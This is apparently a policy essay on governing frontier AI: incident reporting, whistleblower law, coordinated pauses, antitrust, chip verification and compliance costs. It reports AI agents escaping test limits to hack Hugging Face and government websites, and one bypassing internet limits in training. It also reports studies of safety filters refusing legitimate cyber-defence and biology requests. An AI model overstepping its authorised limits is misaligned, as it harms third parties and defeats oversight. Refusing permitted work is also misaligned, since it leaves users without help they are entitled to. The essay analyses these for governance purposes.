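The American reporting triggers exclude most near misses. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so under SB 53 OpenAI would have had to report only if its agents had deceived it in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The law also makes an exception for tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking, but not an escape, so lawyers could dispute whether the exception applies. Reading files on a statistics portal would almost certainly not count as a reportable incident.

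The European Code's cybersecurity category fits the Hugging Face attack much better. OpenAI learned of its agents' involvement on 20 July, so the five-day reporting deadline would have been 25 July. But the AI Act governs models placed on the European market, and OpenAI never meant to release the internal model that led the attack. The company could have argued that only the part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, counted.

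All these deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident. If they had applied to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, New York's deadline would have expired on 15 August, the EU's cybersecurity deadline on 17 August and California's on 27 August, all well before OpenAI's email. None would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August. A developer that rarely checks its records has fewer incidents to report, so a reporting duty works best with a duty to keep records and search them regularly.

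The reports also go to the developer's regulator, so Australia would have learned about its own portal only if an official in Sacramento, Albany or Brussels had passed on the report. SB 53 keeps individual reports out of public records and has the state publish an anonymised summary once a year. This protects sensitive details, but an annual summary is too slow to warn anyone.

A broader reporting trigger would bring in many more reports, most of them trivial, and officials could overlook an important one, as Services Australia did for a day and a half. It helps to ask for a brief warning first and an explanation later. The European Code accepts a basic first report, followed by updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. For breaches of other people's systems, legislators could also require a one-paragraph notice to the owner within 72 hours,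 whether or not anyone was hurt.

### Employees who raise the alarm

If a company ignores a danger, its employees may be the only people who can report it. They risk their jobs, and sometimes a lot of money. In 2024 Vox revealed that departing OpenAI staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the story appeared.

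SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who wins a retaliation suit can recover legal fees.

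This special protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who came across a dangerous agent while working on something else might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and much dangerous AI work is legal. Neither law is meant to protect employees who go to the press. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office runs an anonymous online channel for them.

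Whistleblower laws would not necessarily have helped in July, because there is no sign that OpenAI silenced the team that saw the message board in May. The information didn't reach the people who needed it.

### Warning other companies

The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that its member companies had agreed to share information with one another about flaws that could undermine a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause great harm. A company that discovers a new way to trick models into helping with a pathogen can warn its rivals before it tells the public.

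The arrangement is voluntary, and outsiders can't see how often members use it. The summer's incidents suggest that earlier warnings would have been useful. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed similar break-ins. Both companies might have checked their own tests sooner if OpenAI had told them in May that its agents were getting online. But Hugging Face isn't a member, so a warning shared only within the forum would not have reached it.

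President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 also called for a cyber clearinghouse. Such a clearinghouse collects reports of security flaws and passes them to whoever can repair them. After OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws in a commercial product, OpenAI told the manufacturer, but a clearinghouse could also help to alert other companies that use the product and decide which repairs are most urgent. Its collection of unrepaired flaws would be very attractive to spies, so it needs excellent security. A system for sorting software flaws would not necessarily detect that a model had started to ignore its limits, which was the more worrying news in both incidents.

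### Planning for failed prevention

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' safety frameworks focus on preventing disasters and neglect what everyone should do when prevention fails. Even safeguards that work 99% of the time have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent dangerous situations.

Mengesha attributes the neglect to incentives. A company that prepares for emergencies pays the whole cost, while the benefits go to everyone, including its rivals. Companies also like to keep their options open, which is harder once they have published a promise to shut a model down under certain conditions.

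The paper takes its remedies from other dangerous fields. One is prior commitment, in which each organisation decides in advance what will make it act and what it will do. Another is shared protocols, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's common vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so that officials don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. Mengesha also wants standing venues where the people involved already know one another, like the regular meetings that American agencies hold for operators of critical infrastructure.

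A proposed Scenario Response Registry would combine these ideas. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans that list what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans to find conflicts before an incident occurs. Suppose an AI agent copies itself onto rented servers. The developer might expect the cloud company to shut the servers down within an hour, while the cloud company plans to wait for a court order.

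Organisations with good plans might get lighter regulation or easier access to government contracts, and might forfeit a bond if they did not act when their own triggers were met. The bond is the better idea because a company can write an excellent plan and then not follow it. Lighter regulation should depend on how the company performs in drills. Mengesha accepts that badly chosen triggers would cause false alarms or miss real harm.

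The case for the registry rests on analogies with other industries, since nobody has tried one for AI. The Medicare breach suggests starting with something simpler, a list of contacts. OpenAI needed the phone number of an official who would recognise the problem, and Services Australia needed to know whom to call next. A government could compile that list in a week and test it with an unannounced exercise.

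### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear operators had to learn to share warnings after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, so part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators had made a similar mistake, but that reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn its other customers, but no warning reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

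The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and every company that operated a nuclear plant joined. INPO collects reports of faults, works out which ones could happen elsewhere, and tells the other plants what to change. It also sends teams to inspect each plant for about two weeks, roughly every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies, who know what a well-run control room looks like and are hard to mislead.

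The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades each nuclear plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO showed the industry's chief executives how their plants compared when they met, which embarrassed those with bad grades in front of the people whose opinion they valued most. The reports are confidential, which may help staff speak more freely, but the public has to trust that somebody acts on what staff say.

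Embarrassment was not always enough to make a plant improve. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board of directors, and the company's two top executives soon left. The industry's mutual insurer adds further pressure by requiring INPO membership and considering INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

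Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after 1979. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but federal regulation became stricter too, so nobody can say how much. Peer inspection can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the ignored warning, found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's lid. Neither INPO nor the federal regulator had caught it.

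AI developers could fairly easily copy the nuclear industry's inspections and shared fault reports, but the pressures behind them would be harder to reproduce. Nuclear companies mostly served separate regions, so they lost little by helping one another, and each knew that an accident at the worst plant could close them all. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a rival's accident may bring them business. They also have no federal operating licence to lose and no insurer that covers a catastrophe. An AI version of INPO would therefore need a law that made membership compulsory, let rivals exchange safety information without breaching competition rules, and gave a regulator the inspection reports and the power to stop developers that ignored their findings.

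## Agreements to slow or pause development

A developer that discovers a danger it can't yet control can stop work until it has better safeguards. But if its rivals continue, the public may be hardly any safer. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said developers should slow down together. Each company also paused some of its own work, but decided for itself when to stop and restart.

### What an agreement has to settle

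In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme based on tests for dangerous capabilities. If a new model fails such a test, for example by giving a novice usable instructions for making a pathogen, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the other developers, which pause related work. They study the capability, add safeguards, and resume only when those safeguards meet a set standard.

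A failed test triggers the slowdown or pause. Without an agreed trigger, developers would argue about whether a danger was serious enough to act on while they kept racing. But this trigger also gives developers a reason to test less, so they all have to run the same tests.

The agreement must also define what stops. "Training" could mean building a new model from scratch, improving it later through reinforcement learning, or both. Developers can also use a finished model to help write the code for its successor. If the agreement covers only training from scratch, developers will put more effort into the other two activities. Someone also has to verify that the work has stopped, because no company will trust a rival's claim when billions of dollars are at stake.

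A pause with a fixed end date is easy to check, but the safeguards may not be ready by then. A condition such as "adequate safeguards" fits the purpose better, though each developer will be tempted to declare its own safeguards adequate. Developers that keep buying chips during a pause can also resume with a bigger training run than was possible before, which would undo some of the benefit.

An agreement to slow or pause development needs a penalty for leaving. The simplest is that everyone else resumes too, but that also ends the protection the agreement provided. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their pausing scheme, which hold developers to it through public pressure, a contract between developers, a single auditor that tests all their models, or a law, which is the only one that binds developers that never wanted to join.

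Stopping alone requires no negotiation, but it achieves less than an agreement. If five developers pose equal risks, one that stops removes at most a fifth of the total, and less if its rivals hire its staff and take its customers. A company can still use the time to fix its own faults, and a leading company can delay a dangerous capability. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei, its chief executive, said the company probably lost much of its several-month lead as a result.

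### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to stop alone

Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy no longer requires the company to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

This is the same problem as in the earlier example of two developers. Anthropic is right that a lone pause can backfire, but if every company waits for the others, none ever has to stop. In June, Tech Trenches called an Anthropic pledge to slow down if all its rivals did "a pledge that never has to be kept". Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) describes a similar gap in Amodei's September proposal, in which the only step Anthropic took alone was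 to let outsiders watch.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI was the first to pause training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the July attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its model training. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had suspended the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The suspension lasted two weeks, and OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

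OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's safety framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

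Later that month OpenAI paused again, stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* connects the second pause to several security failures. One agent had bypassed the limits on its internet access during training and reached a public chatbot, and agents had entered government websites without permission. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

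Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company went further in November by delaying its next model's pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, until January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work fell short. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models.

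UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company used the time to move dozens of engineers from improving models to safety, security and monitoring, with more than 100 others due to follow. Staff fixed over 18,000 security issues. Smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the delay.

| | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November | Alaga and Schuett's scheme |
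|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Security failures by its agents | A wish for stronger safeguards | A failed test for dangerous capabilities |
| **What stops** | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Pretraining of the next model | Related work at every participating developer |
| **Who decides on restarting** | OpenAI | Anthropic | Developers, under a standard set in advance |
| **Penalty for restarting early** | None | None | Depends on the version: bad publicity, breach of contract or breach of law |

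Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original start date or see when training begins. But the company had disclosed the delay to investors in October, and a false statement to them could bring legal trouble. METR's evaluators inside Anthropic should also be able to check whether the run has started. OpenAI's second pause is less clear. Webtekno's report on the company's November proposals could not establish whether the pause was still in force, and a rival deciding whether to hold back would have the same difficulty finding out.

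### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

On 28 July, employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories at launch, including Amodei and staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta. The total had passed 1,200 by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

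The open letter from frontier lab employees, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made it easy to sign. The request was still useful, because governments will be too late if they wait until a slowdown is urgent before they work out how to verify one. OpenAI supported the letter as a company and said the world might need to slow down "at some point in the future".

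Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the time had come, because AI was speeding up the development of better AI and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents could attempt. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

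Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much from the models of the time. He believes that one or two extra years now, if researchers used them to make models safer, could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators with access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
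3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying it.

Altman agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote, "Dario is right." Neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not support a joint slowdown. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because customers won't buy a dangerous product. That is a good argument about products that harm their users, but a weaker one about catastrophes, which would mostly harm other people. President Trump also rejected the idea, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting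 on brakes".

### Fourteen days or ninety

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment. It exempts safety and security research, so the company has to decide which projects count as safety.

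In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days with each new generation of AI hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach the level he worries about, so the waits would add 84 days in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is within the one or two years that Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter in either case, because the previous model can go on doing research during each wait. Anthropic's rule is therefore useful mainly for finding out whether a waiting period works at all.

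Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states would develop advanced AI first, and his belief that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer would matter because verification and diplomacy could address the fear of rivals but not the other two objections.

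OpenAI published its own proposals the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. The company wants limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wants developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the test for the first threshold would focus on whether people could still monitor the models.

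An agreement needs a common measure of capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Webtekno reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from techniques such as written reasoning. Altman and his co-author did not propose a way to enforce the limits.

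### When a slowdown becomes a cartel

Rivals that agree to produce less may be breaking the Sherman Act, the main American competition law. The maximum penalties are a $100 million fine for a company and ten years in prison for an individual, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could judge an agreement to slow development in two ways. If they regard it as a "naked" restriction, whose only purpose is to limit output, it is illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. If it is part of a legitimate joint project, courts apply the rule of reason and weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. Developers therefore face less legal risk if they fund safety research together and each set their own release dates than if they promise one another to slow down.

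Good intentions may not protect an agreement to slow development from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court did not accept that competition itself was the danger. AI developers that agreed to slow down would be making a similar argument.

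The lawyers Clubic cites disagree about how serious the antitrust problem is. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks an agreement that prevents catastrophe increases output in the end. He would defend it as an ancillary restraint, a restriction that supports a lawful collaboration. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge thinks the companies have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. He thinks they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated delayed releases as a side effect.

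Common safety standards can also break competition law if companies agree not to exceed them. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. An AI safety standard should therefore be a minimum that any developer may exceed.

In September Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a much wider exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety and said OpenAI had been doing so with Anthropic and Google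 for several weeks.

The administration was unenthusiastic. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, since the two together could protect them from new competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for a cartel. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a complaint similar to Ferguson's. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported similar doubts in Congress.

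Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law allowed some cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that two Biden-era officials, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for an exemption. Woodward alluded to a 2014 government statement that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. That statement would cover a warning about a new way to defeat safeguards, but not necessarily an agreement about how fast to develop models or when to release them.

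Companies also lack general guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the existing guidelines in December 2024. The next administration asked for comments on a replacement but had not issued one when the newsletter aicentral published *The “Safety” Cartel*, which describes the gap.

The officials are probably right that developers can share safety information without an exemption. A joint limit on speed is much riskier, and a meeting with the Justice Department would not protect companies from private lawsuits. A law that made every developer wait 60 days would avoid most of the difficulty, because the companies would be obeying Congress rather than making a deal. They can also lobby for such a law together, which American courts generally protect. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that beginning with domestic regulation may be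 good for broader reasons, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first.

### If China keeps going

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. If American companies were eight months ahead and stopped completely, China would catch up in eight months. If they went at half speed, China would take 16 months, but the American companies would make eight months of progress in that time. Either way, they would gain eight extra months for safety work. A country that slows down alone can't gain more time than its lead, unless it also slows its rival.

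Amodei wants to slow China by other means. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on advanced chips and the machines that make them, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. A rival that depends on copying will slow down somewhat when the leader does, because it has less to copy. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But if the aim is to gain one or two years and the lead is only several months, China has to slow down too.

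The United States and China took a small step in September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned their next exchange for no later than November. Neither measure limits what either country can build, but the channel could help prevent misunderstandings. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick call could keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack by the US government. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay.

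### Counting chips

Countries that distrust each other need a way to check that all sides are keeping to an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes starting with computing power. Belfield thought that by 2030 a training run could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's and draw 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. A data centre that size would be hard to hide. Its chips also come from few suppliers, with only one to three companies at many steps in the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods under nuclear export controls.

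Belfield proposes four institutions:

- **Domestic regulation.** Developers would notify their government before a frontier training run and assess the risks. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run, and later the release of the model.
- **An international AI agency.** It would set common safeguards, monitor countries' compliance and share the benefits of AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear energy.
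- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. The model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons.
- **An allied public-private partnership.** The United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training together at highly secure sites.

The reward for joining any of these agreements is access to chips. To check how a data centre uses its chips, Belfield suggests that auditors could send mathematical challenges to a random sample of them. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be running a secret training job. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the method protects trade secrets. If a secret training run occupied 1% of a country's registered chips, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. But a smuggled chip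 would never be in the sample, so Belfield also wants unique identification numbers, a registry and records of every transfer.

These checks suit large pretraining runs. They would be much worse at enforcing Amodei's waiting period, because a chip looks equally busy whether a model is translating documents or improving its successor. Inspectors would have to read the company's records to tell the difference, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors do that soon. Belfield also wrote before Trump rescinded Biden's order on reporting large training runs, which was one of the domestic rules he meant to build on.

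### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Nuclear treaties show that hostile countries can limit a dangerous technology. Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and far fewer have nuclear weapons than many experts feared in the 1960s. But Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

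AI would be harder to control than nuclear material in some ways. The IAEA can measure plutonium, and it treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. The computing power needed for a dangerous model isn't fixed, because better methods reduce it every year. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved greatly or developers could spread training across many sites. AI that improves its own algorithms makes such large improvements more likely. A thief can also copy a model's weights in full and leave the original behind, which is impossible with plutonium.

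Countries would also have to give up more than they do by forgoing nuclear weapons. Most countries can get nuclear electricity without building a bomb, but the same AI model may be both dangerous and profitable. China would gain access to chips by joining Belfield's agreement, but that access is worth less if China expects to make good chips itself.

According to Infobae, Amodei compares a speed limit on self-improving AI to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet missiles in the 1970s, and thinks such a limit is only just possible. The first SALT agreement capped missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the warheads on each missile, so both countries added more warheads. If an AI treaty capped only chips or large training runs, developers would similarly put more effort into algorithms. The cap would still remove the quickest route to more powerful models, but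 negotiators would have to revise it often.

### Who would control a joint project

A single allied project would end the race between its members, because one body would set the pace for all of them. Belfield argues that it could also be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one country or by large technology companies. He proposes starting with a pilot, increasing funding gradually, bringing in the remaining projects and eventually seeking agreements with adversaries.

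But whoever ran the project might control the most powerful technology in the world, with no competitor able to expose its mistakes. A government could use it to spy on opponents or rig an election. In September Altman said AI could go very badly in two ways, through loss of control or through the concentration of power in one person or company. Concentration in one government would be at least as dangerous, since a government also has police and an army. China might also respond to an American-led project by racing harder.

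The members could reduce the danger by requiring several governments to approve each major use of the models and by letting independent inspectors report to all their parliaments. These checks would be weakest if the country hosting the computers ignored its allies. Starting with an inspection agency is safer, because it can verify a slowdown without owning a powerful model.

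## What guardrails cost, and who bears it

Because of guardrails, developers do extra compliance work, customers get new models later, safety filters block some legitimate requests, and small companies may find it harder to compete. Most published cost estimates cover only compliance work, which is probably the smallest of these four burdens for a frontier developer.

### Compliance work at frontier developers

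The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which used the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the strictest version then under negotiation. For each model, the nonprofit assumed five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months, an outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

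This comes to about €820,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, or 1.34% of the investment needed to build it. At 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, it is about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of an investment of €2 billion. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to underestimate their cost, and it left out the cost of protecting model weights and monitoring models after release. Even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would be less than 1% of the cost of the largest model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts this year's training programmes at hundreds of millions of dollars each, and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027.

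Compliance costs look even smaller next to revenue. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, warns that the Act burdens American companies but gives no figure for the cost of complying. She reports that Microsoft's annual revenue was $281.7 billion, or about €1.4 million every three minutes. Her stronger point is that the EU bases fines on worldwide revenue. The maximum fine for general-purpose models is 3%, which would be about $8.5 billion for Microsoft, whose whole AI business brings in $13 billion a year. A company can avoid a fine by complying, but when the rules are vague, the size of the fine may make it overcautious.

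American estimates are rougher. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, had several language models read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours of work it would create for a frontier developer. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $100 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $281,000, or 0.06% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. Rinehart opposed the bill, so he had no reason to choose a method that made it look cheap, and the version he used was stricter than the law that takes effect in January.

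The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that published his article, has been more favorable to the laws that states eventually passed. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point".

Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports on large AI models. According to *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, the department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Three trade associations said this was far too low. They may be right, but official estimates of paperwork can be too high as well as too low. A 2018 federal review found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

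The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 describes several costs to the state's budget as "unknown but potentially significant", so taxpayers bear part of the cost too.

### The €31 billion claim

The best-known figure for the AI Act is much larger. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years (Mueller, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*). The center took its data from a study that another think tank, CEPS, had carried out for the European Commission.

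In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS objected that the center had misread the study. CEPS had estimated that compliance could add 17% to the cost of a high-risk AI system, such as software that decides which students a school admits. The center appears to have applied the 17% to all investment in AI, but CEPS assumed that only about 10% of systems would be high-risk. Correcting this alone cuts the total to about €3 billion. The 17% also applies only to companies that don't already meet any of the requirements, so the true total should be even lower.

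The uncorrected number is still cited. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) says that the Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, now estimates the cost at €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. That is about five times the corrected figure.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that the Commission, by contrast, first put the maximum burden on a company at €10,000 and has since admitted that several of its estimates may be too low. The Commission also calculated that its proposed amendments to the Act could save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of the saving would come from dropping the requirement that companies make sure their staff understand AI.

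That duty had little to do with catastrophic risk, but it applied to a very large number of companies. The number of companies a rule covers often affects its total cost more than how demanding it is. California's economists estimated that a privacy risk assessment would take a business 120 hours and cost $6,768, but that the total for the first year would be $207 million. Interface, a European think tank, expects the safety chapter of the European Code to cover only 5 to 15 developers at a time. Even if 15 developers each spent €1.4 million, the total would be only €21 million.

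### Delay

Delay probably costs frontier developers much more than paperwork, but there seems to be no good published figure for the cost of delay. Suppose a company earns $13 billion a year from AI, as Microsoft did, and a new model would raise that by 10%. A 30-day wait would postpone about $107 million of sales, more than 60 times The Future Society's compliance estimate for the largest model.

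A month's delay reduces a company's profit by less than the revenue it loses, because the company also saves the cost of running the model. A company that waits alone loses some sales to its rivals, but if every developer has to wait, most of the cost falls on customers, who go without a better model for that month. A mandatory delay can therefore cost developers less than a voluntary one of the same length, but cost the public more.

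The Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks in June, and both Anthropic and OpenAI paused training later in the year. These episodes could provide real data on the cost of delay if the companies published what they lost.

### Filters that refuse legitimate work

When a safety filter refuses a harmless question, it mostly hurts the person who asked. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured refusals on 2,390 real examples from a competition in which American college students defend computer networks. Models refused defensive requests that contained security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as neutrally worded requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. Models refused more often when users explained that they had permission, perhaps because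 attackers claim the same thing.

Biologists have similar trouble. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and supporting software and found that they refused routine research requests at significant rates but missed many concealed threats. The systems reacted to the wording of a request rather than the biology, so they could refuse a harmless task that contained a flagged keyword and miss a hazard hidden in a protein file.

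bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test from September. A molecular biologist asked how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells. Laboratories use it to remove human DNA from a patient's sample so that they can identify an infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models all answered. The biologist gave the two best open-weight answers 85% and Opus 5's answer 75%. One question and one grader can't establish which model is better, but the refusal clearly didn't keep the information from anyone.

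Developers sometimes accept more refusals to release a model sooner. When Fable 5 returned in July, users complained that it flagged school-level questions about caterpillars and mitochondria. In a notice quoted in NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026), Anthropic told them that the safeguards were "intentionally broad" and allowed it to offer the model's abilities earlier. Most customers may be better off with a crude filter now than a precise one a few months later, but biologists may not be.

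Some evidence suggests that better filters could avoid many refusals of legitimate requests. *BioTIER* (2026) compared 52 models and found that most answered the large majority of harmless biology questions. It also concluded that models can refuse more dangerous questions without refusing more harmless ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a specialised screening tool that refused none of 288 legitimate research plans. But its developers generated those plans from fixed templates, and real scientists vary their wording far more.

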